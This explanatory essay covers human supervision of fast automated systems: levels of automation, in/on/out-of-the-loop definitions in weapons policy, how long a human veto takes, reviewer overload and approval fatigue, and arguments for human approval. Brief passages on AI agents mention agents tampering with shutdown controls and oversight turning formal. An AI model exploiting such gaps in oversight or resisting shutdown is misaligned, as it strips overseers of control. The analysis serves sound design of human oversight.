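# Human Supervision of Machine-Speed Systems: In, On and Out of the Loop

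## Levels of automation and the three modes of supervision

Human supervision of automated systems means keeping a person responsible for a machine that senses and acts by itself. The person can approve each act beforehand (in the loop), watch the machine work with the power to stop it (on the loop), or have no way to intervene while it runs (out of the loop). These phrases come from control engineering. Military planners, lawyers and regulators now use them, or similar ones, in rules for weapons and artificial intelligence.

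These arrangements work less well at machine speed, when a system acts and the effect is complete before a person could notice, judge and respond. Guns that shoot down rockets, trading programs and the protective switches on power lines all work at that pace. Their supervisors may have the authority to veto an act but too little time to use it. Whether a veto can change the outcome depends largely on the veto window, which is the time between the moment a person could first learn of an act and the last moment when anyone could prevent its effect. Before asking how long that window must be, it helps to know what the supervisor is doing, and the terms for that are less settled than their use in policy suggests.

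### Supervisory control

A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control sets a speed and a following distance. The car then measures the gap to the vehicle ahead by radar and works the throttle and brakes, while the driver watches the road and can take over by touching the pedal. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine and monitors it while the machine carries out the task through its own sensors and actuators (the parts that move something). It involves two feedback loops, a fast one in which the car measures and corrects, and a slow one in which the driver sets, watches and adjusts. A human "in the loop" is a necessary link in the fast loop, while a human "on the loop" watches it from outside.

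Much of the early thinking concerned undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what was then known about remotely operated vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-of-a-kind jobs alone. So the practical course was to give a remote-controlled arm a modest computer and leave the planning to a person.

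At the same MIT laboratory, T. L. Brooks was building such an arm for a thesis. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator used dedicated buttons to compose a short program: place the hand on the nut, grip with a set force, turn half a turn, and pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and turned again. Otherwise it dropped the nut in a box. The operator saved the program under one button and pressed it to start the arm. While the arm worked, the operator could take control by pulling on the control stick or press STOP, which halted the arm until the operator gave a signal.

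That arm already has most of the controls that people now propose for much faster machines. The button press is an approval. The stick and the STOP button are interrupts, commands that halt a process already under way. The resistance test is a preset limit, a rule that people set before operation and the machine enforces without needing their approval. Unlike the faster machines, an arm unscrewing a nut moves slowly enough for its operator to use all of these controls.

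### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of levels of automation, each level being a way of dividing a task between person and computer. They wanted to counter a popular notion of the time, that a system was either automated or it was not, as Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Authors have reworded the scale several times. In the form they mostly quote today, it runs roughly as follows:

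1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lays out the full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts without asking, then always informs the person.
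8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. The computer chooses and acts on its own and takes no account of the person.

For supervision at speed, the steps from level 5 to level 7 matter most, because they change what happens when the operator doesn't respond. For example, the control system of a waterworks may detect what looks like a burst pipe that can be contained by closing a valve. At level 5, the system closes the valve only if the operator approves. If the operator is away from the desk, the valve stays open and the street may flood. At level 6, the system notifies the operator that the valve will close in thirty seconds unless the operator cancels. If the operator is away, the valve closes whether or not the pipe has burst. At level 7, the system closes the valve at once and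 the operator reads about it afterwards.

If the operator stays silent, the machine does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. At level 7, silence has no effect because the machine has already acted. An inattentive or overloaded operator therefore causes delay at level 5 and lets all the machine's mistakes through at level 6. Which failure is worse depends on the task, since a needless missile launch does far more harm than a needless valve closure.

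In the 1978 definition of level 6, the computer informed the person in plenty of time to stop the act. The later version specifies only a restricted time, which may be too short even to read the message. As that time shrinks, level 6 turns into level 7 without any change to the design on paper. Rollback, which means undoing an act after it has taken effect, can make up for the lost veto at level 7 if the act is reversible. An operator who learns a minute late that a valve closed can use it to reopen the valve, but it can't help after an explosion.

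### Four stages, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task the machine does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

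Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets and artillery shells, illustrates how the level of automation can differ between stages of a task. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, describes how the system works. Acquisition is automatic, with radar detecting incoming projectiles up to 70 kilometres away. Analysis is also automatic, and the system recommends a response a split second after detection. Selection is at level 5, because an operator must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. Execution is near the top of the scale, because an interceptor missile does the rest once the command is given.

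Iron Dome is therefore a human-in-the-loop system at only one of the four stages. The operator's approval is really required, but everything the operator knows about the rocket comes from stages that the machine has already completed. The operator can catch a mistake in the choice of response, but is much less likely to catch one in the information behind that choice, because the operator has no other source and no time to find one.

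The South Korean SGR-1, a sentry gun that Human Rights Watch also described, divides the stages differently. Its heat and motion sensors find people in the Demilitarized Zone and alert a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person before deciding whether to shoot. The soldiers make the decision and do part of the analysis, using information that the sensors do not supply. However, the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers reported that the gun has an automatic mode in which it can make the decision itself. If so, the SGR-1 has no fixed level of automation, because switching modes changes the level.

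### The loop terms in policy

*Losing Humanity* also defined the three loop terms as much of the later debate has used them. The Human Rights Watch report divided robotic weapons into those that select targets and deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), those that do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that do so without any human input (out of the loop). The US Air Force had already forecast that humans would increasingly be "on" the loop rather than in it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions".

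For fast machines, a rule that Human Rights Watch attached to these definitions is more useful. The group counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. The obvious candidate was C-RAM, an American gun system that destroys incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The report quotes Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who observed that C-RAM operators have half a second to override the machine and that few of them are willing to challenge what they take to be its better judgment.

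By that rule, C-RAM looks like an out-of-the-loop weapon. Yet Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) classes such defences separately, as "automatic" rather than autonomous, because they run a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment and aim at munitions. There is a sensible case for treating them more leniently, but it rests on what the gun shoots at and where it stands, not on the operator's half-second.

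Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first national policy on fully autonomous weapons. It sorts weapons into semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous ones. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes this definition and describes it as widely used in international debate.

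The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if it needs no further human input, whether or not a supervisor is watching it. Human Rights Watch matched the Pentagon's classes to the loop terms and found that "autonomous" covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons. The Pentagon has separate rules for supervised autonomous weapons, including an easier approval process for those that defend bases and ships.

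The semi-autonomous class does not quite match "in the loop" either, because it includes weapons that engage specific targets *or types of targets* that an operator has selected. An operator who selects a type of target has not approved each act. This is closer to a pre-authorised response, an action that people approve in advance for a defined class of events. The Department of Defense does require semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lose communications, they do not pick targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Without that rule, losing the radio link could move a weapon from one mode to another.

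The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), changed the wording more than the substance. It replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised" and dropped "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The new definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), still includes supervised systems. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive elsewhere defines an operator as a person, although the omission of "human" could suggest that a machine might serve as one.

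Neither version requires a human in the loop, but both require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen on-the-loop weapons would satisfy this requirement. The Department of Defense's definitions exclude cyberspace capabilities and everything that is not a weapon, so they don't cover a program that disconnects computers during an attack, however fast it acts.

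The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, defined the terms differently in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. "In the loop" meant that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which the group considered often neither possible nor desirable. "On the loop" meant that people can intervene while designing the system and monitor it in operation. The group also added "human in command", the ability to oversee a system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. Human in command falls outside the ten levels because it concerns the choice to switch a machine on. This makes it attractive for fast machines, because a person can take a week over that choice even if the machine then acts in a millisecond. Article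 14 of the EU's AI Act later made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement.

### Authors who use the same words for other things

*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay on defence against hypersonic missiles for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, nearly reverses the usual meanings of "in the loop" and "on the loop". It defines a human in the loop as having complete control to start or stop the automation, and a human on the loop as controlling only the planning. An operator who can halt a missile battery in mid-engagement is therefore in the loop by this definition but on the loop by Human Rights Watch's. Two officers could agree that hypersonic defence needs "a human on the loop" and still disagree about whether anyone can stop the interceptors.

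Cowen and Williams also used two terms that avoid the confusion. Under "management by consent" (level 5), the machine waits for the operator's agreement, and under "management by exception" (level 6), it proceeds unless the operator objects. They preferred consent, arguing that it keeps operators engaged and less prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over evidence against it. But they made an exception for situations with almost no time available, where the choice is hardest.

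In machine learning, by contrast, a "human in the loop" is often a person who labels examples or ranks outputs to improve a model in its next round of training. Cowen and Williams proposed experiments of this kind, in which experts choose the better of two computer-generated strike plans and explain why. This person influences what the machine does later but need not be present when it acts.

### Where the modes and the levels part company

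Here, "in the loop" means the machine waits for approval before each act, "on the loop" means it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" means nobody can intervene while it runs. Under these definitions, the modes map only loosely onto the levels of automation.

| Mode | Levels that fit | Nearest class in Directive 3000.09 | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
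| In the loop | 5 (at levels 1 to 4 the person also chooses or performs the act) | Semi-autonomous | The class also covers approval of a type of target, with no approval of each act |
| On the loop | 6 | Operator-supervised autonomous | With a very short pause, level 6 works like level 7 |
| Out of the loop | 10, and 7 to 9 for any single act | Autonomous | The class includes supervised weapons; at levels 7 to 9 a person may still be able to stop the next act |

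The problem in the bottom row arises because the scale describes a single decision, while a mode of supervision describes a lasting arrangement. The Phalanx, the naval gun from which C-RAM derives, fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Human Rights Watch, or 50 to 75 a second. A sailor cannot veto individual rounds, but can stop the rest of a burst by shutting the gun off after one second. Whether that counts as supervision depends on how much harm the gun did in that second.

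The upper levels also differ only in what the person learns and when, with levels 7, 8 and 9 ranking machines by how freely they report. A well-informed person may still be unable to intervene. Conversely, an operator with a working stop button may not be told anything that would prompt them to use it. The scale combines knowledge of an action and power over it in a single ranking, although a person needs both to veto the action.

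### Two meanings of "out of the loop"

Psychologists who study automation use "out of the loop" in a different sense. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* defines the out-of-the-loop performance problem this way: when full automation fails, people who have worked with it are less able to do the task by hand than people who did it by hand all along. The usual explanation is that they have lost situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

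"Out of the loop" describes an arrangement when used in policy and a person's condition when used in psychology. A driver two hours into a motorway journey on cruise control, with a foot near the brake, is on the loop by any policy definition but may be well out of the loop in the psychologist's sense. An official who certifies that "the operator is not out of the loop" is therefore certifying only the arrangement. The performance problem mostly concerns people whom a policy document would place on the loop, since a person with no means of intervening cannot take over. How much slower and worse these people are when they do take over has to be measured by experiment.

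### What critics say about the levels

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Pentagon stop basing its thinking on levels of autonomy. The board objected that these levels focus attention on the computer, when success depends on how the computer and its operator work together.

*Coactive Design* (Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) develops this point. When a machine takes over part of a job, the people around it now need to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and be able to redirect it, and the machine in turn needs things from them. A level number records who does the work but not these dependencies. Two air-defence consoles could both be at level 6 with a ten-second veto, but one might show the track, the reason for the classification and a cancel button, while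 the other shows only a flashing box. An operator would probably catch far more errors with the first.

Ranking systems by level of automation also encourages the idea that more automation always means less human control, which is often false. Anti-lock brakes, for example, pump the brakes automatically, which lets the driver steer during an emergency stop.

In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replied that critics faulted the scale for giving no guidance on system design, which the original work was never meant to give. He added that a taxonomy of levels can take many forms. His reply seems fair as history, but other researchers did turn levels into design advice. The abstract of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, improve their situation awareness and reduce out-of-the-loop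 problems, which is a prediction about how people will behave and can fail.

Jamieson and Skraaning think it largely has. They reported that, in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, human-factors models had been of little use for predicting how operators perform. They were responding to David Kaber, a prominent researcher on levels of automation, and agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence. Both sides wanted research to move away from constrained, artificial tasks and toward the problems that designers of real systems face. They disagree mainly about whether designers need better models of levels or a different kind of knowledge.

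Some of the critics' concerns now appear in policy. The Department of Defense now requires the interface of every class of weapon to give transparent feedback on the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The levels are still a useful shorthand for whether the system will act if the operator does not respond. An engineer can tell from "level 6" that the system will act unless the operator objects, but not how long the operator has to object or what the operator can see during that time.

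## How much time a human veto needs

At level 6, the waterworks operator had thirty seconds to stop a valve from closing. In that time the operator would have to notice the alarm, work out whether a pipe had burst or a gauge had failed, decide what to do, and click "cancel". The valve's controller would then have to receive the command and obey it. Each step has a latency, meaning the time it takes, and the veto works only if the latencies add up to less than the veto window:

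noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the machine's delay in obeying < veto window

If an operator has thirty seconds to veto an action, an alarm that arrives ten seconds late leaves twenty. The deadline for a veto depends on the machine. A veto may still work some seconds after a reversible valve starts to move, but an unguided shell cannot be recalled once it is fired.

### From reflex to judgment

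People respond fastest to a signal that they expect and that calls for only one response. For *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues asked 1,469 adults to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after a correction for equipment delays. The researchers estimated that detecting the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds, and moving the finger took most of the rest. The volunteers missed about 3% of the signals, even though the test lasted only four minutes and they had nothing else to do.

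People take longer to react when there are several possible signals, each needing its own response. *Information Theory and Cognition* describes an experiment from 1885 in which the German philosopher Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and raise the finger that matched the numeral they saw. W. E. Hick later used Merkel's data along with his own to show that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Hick's law gives the time as α log(M + 1), where M is the number of equally likely signals, α is a constant that depends on the experiment, and the 1 accounts for the possibility that no signal comes. As a rough rule, each doubling of the options adds 150 milliseconds. If reacting to one signal takes 0.25 seconds, choosing among eight would take about 0.7 seconds.

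Practice weakens this effect. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites some experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many options they had. Drills could therefore make control room staff choose almost as fast as they react by reflex, but only for the events covered in the drills.

In all these experiments, the volunteers knew beforehand what each signal meant. There is no standard time for judging an unfamiliar situation, because the time varies so much with the situation. The closest large body of measurements comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle and then signal the driver to take over. The driver, who may be reading or watching a film, has to look up, make sense of the traffic and choose whether to brake or steer.

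In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, give a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds for 520 cases from the literature. Drivers who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, hardly longer than a choice reaction, while drivers who received a sixty-second countdown took nearly twenty seconds.

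Timing in these studies stops when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, before the driver has regained control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports that drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react to the takeover request and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest driver took 21.2 seconds to regain control after reacting.

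People also hurry when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average with three seconds' warning, and in 3.04 seconds with seven. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another study found the best situation awareness with 16 to 30 seconds. Even longer warnings may not help, since Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse when the warning is unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

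Someone deciding whether an odd pattern of network traffic is an attack or a backup job will probably need longer than a driver, who already knows what a road looks like. Long spells of monitoring can slow people further.

### People and machines on one scale

Supervised machines operate over a far wider range of timescales. The figures below for the exchange, the relay and the intruder are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary with the equipment and the attacker.

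| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| An electronic exchange matches a market order | Well under a thousandth of a second |
| A relay detects a short circuit and a breaker cuts the line | Roughly a tenth of a second or less |
| A person presses a button at an expected signal | 0.23 seconds |
| A C-RAM operator can still override the gun | 0.5 seconds |
| A person responds to one of eight known signals | About 0.7 seconds |
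| A driver first brakes or steers after a takeover request | 2.7 seconds on average |
| A driver reacts and then regains control of the car | 7 seconds on average |
| An intruder moves from one computer to others on a network | Minutes to hours, sometimes less than a minute |

Nobody can veto a single market order or a relay trip, because both are over before a person could detect a signal. An operator at a C-RAM console has half a second, which is enough time to react but not to consider whether the radar has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a mortar round. Other missile defences deal with weapons that take longer to arrive, and may give their operators tens of seconds or more. A network intrusion usually leaves time for judgment, although an automated attack can complete individual steps in less than a second.

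A machine that relies on a human response can also leave too little time for one. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that, in tests of real vehicles, one car warned its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and a second car did so 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the shortest average among the 520 takeover times.

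Designers who want a considered response tend to allow much more time than a choice reaction takes. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) surveys 19 response windows documented for existing products and standards. The windows for double-clicks and start-up hotkeys are roughly as long as a choice reaction or shorter, and pop-up notices stay on screen for one to ten seconds. Regulated takeovers in cars and log-in approvals on a phone allow ten seconds or more.

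### The odds of a veto arriving in time

An average response time can make a window look safer than it is. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding quickly and a minority taking far longer. A window set at the average would be too short for many of those slower drivers.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe times like these. Suppose that an operator's latency is lognormal with a median of 8 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. These parameters are illustrative and do not come from any measured control room. The chance that a veto arrives within a window of W seconds is then

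P(latency < W) = Φ((ln W − ln 8) / 0.6)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The last column of the next table shows what happens if the machine needs one more second to obey.

| Veto window | Vetoes in time if the machine obeys at once | Vetoes in time if it takes one second to obey |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 4 seconds | 12% | 5% |
| 8 seconds | 50% | 41% |
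| 20 seconds | 94% | 93% |
| 30 seconds | 99% | 98% |

A one-second delay in the machine more than halves the success rate in a four-second window but hardly affects it in a twenty-second one. The benefit of training also depends on the length of the window. If practice cut the median response time from 8 seconds to 4, the success rate would rise from 12% to 50% in a four-second window but stay below 0.1% in a half-second one.

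The exact spread matters less than the length of the window. In the driving experiment with the sixty-second countdown, the times varied somewhat less, equivalent to a log standard deviation of about 0.45. That value would put 6% of vetoes within four seconds and 98% within twenty. A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats latency as independent of the window, whereas drivers speed up when time is short. It may therefore underestimate how many operators would press the button within four seconds, and it does not estimate how many of them would be right to do so.

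### More acts than one person can review

The calculation also assumes that the operator is free when the alarm comes. If a system performs 30 actions a minute and each needs ten seconds of review, it creates 300 seconds of review work every minute. One person working without pause can review only six of the 30. If the system waits for approval, the queue grows by 24 actions a minute and reaches 1,440 after an hour; otherwise, four-fifths of the actions go ahead without review.

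A reviewer who picks acts at random will see, on average, at most a fifth of the harmful ones. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest selecting the doubtful cases beforehand. For example, a tool could exclude from review the job applicants whom an automated assessment has clearly treated fairly. The reviewer then has time for the rest, but will not see a harmful act that the tool has passed as safe.

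Reviewing a fifth of the acts may be too little, even with selection. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems that were almost equally accurate alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At 30 acts a minute and ten seconds per review, either share would take two reviewers, and at 39.2% they would have almost no time to spare.

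Reviewers under this kind of pressure can keep up by looking less carefully. Someone who spends two seconds on each act can approve all 30, and the log will record a human approval for every one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue", in which people who face one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

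*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a fixed capacity for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more people. The paper also recommends inserting known errors among the approval requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. That seems a better test than counting approvals, because a reviewer who approves everything would fail it.

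### Four kinds of veto

The effect of a slow response depends on the form the veto takes. When a human must approve an act beforehand, a slow response only delays the machine, but the delay can defeat the purpose, as when an Iron Dome operator approves an interceptor after the rocket has passed out of reach. Waiting can do less harm when the machine has other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the act under review and letting the others continue. Once the reviewer has answered, the system should check the suspended steps against current conditions before running them.

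An objection that misses the time limit has no effect, even if it comes 4.1 seconds into a four-second window, so the odds in the table above apply in full.

Delay matters less when an operator interrupts a series of acts. If harm accumulates at a steady rate, the damage equals that rate multiplied by the latency. Suppose a faulty program pays out £200 a second in mistaken refunds. Stopping it after eight seconds limits the loss to £1,600, and stopping it after a minute limits the loss to £12,000, still far less than the £720,000 it would pay out in an hour. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. A stop that came minutes late could still have saved much of the money.

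Slow responses add substantially to the expected loss. In the illustrative distribution above, the median latency is 8 seconds but the average is 9.6, so the expected loss is about £1,900 rather than £1,600. The loss also grows faster than the latency if the harm compounds. If malware doubles the number of infected computers every ten seconds, one infection becomes two after ten seconds and 64 after a minute. If most of the harm comes from the first act in the series, an interrupt prevents very little of it.

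Rollback can leave the most time for a veto, because it works until somebody relies on the result. A bank may be able to reverse a mistaken transfer the next morning if the recipient hasn't yet withdrawn the money. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may both fail with AI agents, some of which take irreversible actions. Halting an agent also doesn't repair what it has already done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore gives whoever controls the agent's working environment a duty to halt the agent and, where necessary, reverse its effects.

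### What a veto needs besides time

Sterz and colleagues argue that a supervisor needs four things to be effective. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or the effects of what it does. The second is epistemic access, knowing enough to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it. The third is self-control, which tiredness or boredom can take away, and the fourth is intentions that fit the job.

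A broken stop button gives the supervisor no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call it a "pseudo-option", and they say the same of a workplace that ignores the supervisor's actions by default. Causal power and epistemic access both depend on time. A supervisor who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it, and if the override is available for only a split second, the supervisor may not reach the button.

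They do count some very fast vetoes as real decisions. In their example, a supervisor realises that a factory robot is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They accept that others might call this instinct rather than a decision. Taken literally, the example wouldn't work, because the supervisor's hand needs about a quarter of a second to move and the robot would strike first. The reflex could work with about half a second to spare, because the danger is visible at a glance and there is one obvious thing to do, but a person watching a list of outgoing payments has no such cue.

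An operator may have a working stop button but lack the authority to press it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list authority alongside usable evidence, time and a means of changing the outcome, and conclude that without these conditions approval becomes largely formal. If an operator has to telephone a manager before pressing stop, the call adds to the latency. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also includes willingness, which depends on how much risk people will tolerate and how responsible they feel. Sterz and colleagues give a plausible example of how willingness could fail: supervisors who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass because they can't explain their objection well enough.

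Operators should also be able to stop a machine without its cooperation. The Singapore Consensus advises developers to build shutdown controls outside an AI agent's own reasoning, so that the agent cannot tamper with them.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Sterz and colleagues quote it, calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Some machines can't reach such a state immediately. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash its driver wanted to avoid, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air. A self-driving car can pull over onto the hard shoulder instead, but the time this takes is part of its delay in responding to the stop command.

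Stopping a machine can harm the people who depend on it, even when the machine itself can stop safely. An operator who wrongly overrides C-RAM lets a mortar round land among the people the gun was defending. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, whether an intervention is feasible depends partly on the harm from a mistaken intervention and the harm from doing nothing.

How sure an operator should be before stopping the machine depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the machine's act is wrong, H the harm if a wrong act goes ahead, and S the harm of stopping a right one. Stopping does less harm on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × S, which means when p is greater than S / (S + H). If a needless stop does nine times as much harm as a wrong act, the operator should be more than 90% sure the act is wrong, but if the wrong act does nine times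 as much harm, just over 10% is enough. C-RAM operators' reluctance to override the gun may therefore be partly sound, even if automation bias also plays a part.

Operators usually need time to become more certain, so the machines that are most dangerous to stop tend to need the longest veto windows. A partial stop can help. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers let operators slow or pause an agent, isolate it, or shut it down completely. Where a brief slowdown does little harm, the operator can order one on a slight suspicion and use the time to find out whether a fuller stop is needed.

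## The case for human approval of each consequential act

The simplest way to give people time for judgment is to make the machine wait for their approval. This idea has well-organised defenders where the act may kill someone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps their victims, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. So do Human Rights Watch, many governments and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. They agree that a person must judge whether a particular use of force is right, though they do not all ask for approval of every shot, and the ICRC accepts some weapons that fire by themselves. Their reasons concern law, morality, error and delay.

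### Legal judgement about a particular attack

International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It also forbids attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC argues that only people can apply these rules, because how they apply depends on the circumstances of each attack.

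An autonomous weapon compares its sensor readings with a target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC gives examples of what a profile can miss. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire. A profile for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers use will also fit the trucks that civilians are fleeing in. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps legal protection from attack, but one who steals them for the enemy loses it during the theft.

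The facts can also change after a commander switches the weapon on. A civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed is a lawful target only while it serves a military purpose. If a weapon is launched at noon and strikes at three, the commander has to know at noon what the vehicle will be doing at three. Someone who approves the strike just before it happens can check whether the vehicle is still in military use.

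This is a strong argument for human judgement but a weaker one for approval at the last moment. The ICRC accepts that commanders can make the legal assessment when they activate a weapon, provided the assessment covers every strike the weapon might make throughout its area and period of operation. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits, and hardly ever when the targets are people. It therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would come close to requiring approval of each attack on a person, since a human would have to choose the target.

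### Moral responsibility

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned in August 2026 that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises the moral case as a fear of losing human agency, dignity and moral responsibility.

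On this view, it matters whether anyone decided that a particular person should die. A soldier who shoots someone could have held fire, perhaps out of mercy. If an autonomous weapon kills the same person because some measurements fitted a profile, the commander who launched it may not have known that the person existed.

A commander who knows only the type of target has made a much less specific choice than one who knows the target, the time and the place. The first commander is arguably still responsible for the attack, just as someone who lays a mine is responsible for the explosion. The ICRC agrees that the decision to attack is always a human one and that people remain accountable for it.

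This argument does not depend on how often machines make mistakes, so better technology cannot refute it. For the same reason, it may not persuade someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, requiring human approval would lead to more civilian deaths.

### Errors that the machine cannot recognise

A well-designed machine can flag a blurred image as doubtful, but has much more trouble with a clear reading that fits the target profile for the wrong reason. The ICRC lists several ways this could happen in war, including hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons. An enemy will look for such weaknesses, so good results in peacetime tests may not carry over to the battlefield.

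A person can catch some of these errors by knowing something the designers left out, such as that a ceasefire began an hour ago. But the person needs a source of information other than the system itself, which an Iron Dome operator lacks.

The ICRC (2019) also found support in civilian engineering, where industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision and intervention, or for a fail-safe. These standards support oversight in general more than approval of each act, since pilots do not approve each small correction an autopilot makes.

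### Delay, and the case of Stanislav Petrov

Requiring human approval can also stop a false alarm from growing into a war. Suppose two hostile states each have a system that responds to an apparent attack within two seconds, and each response looks like a new attack to the other side. Ten responses would take twenty seconds. If a person took two minutes to approve each one, they would take twenty minutes, long enough for one government to telephone the other. Critics reply that a state that waits for approval may lose to one that does not.

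The best-known example of a person stopping a false alarm comes from the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov had to judge whether the warning was real and tell his superiors. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need part of that time to choose a response. By his later account, Petrov decided within about five minutes and reported a false alarm.

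Petrov had learned to expect a first strike of hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. The ground radars showed nothing, but any missiles might still have been below their horizon. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

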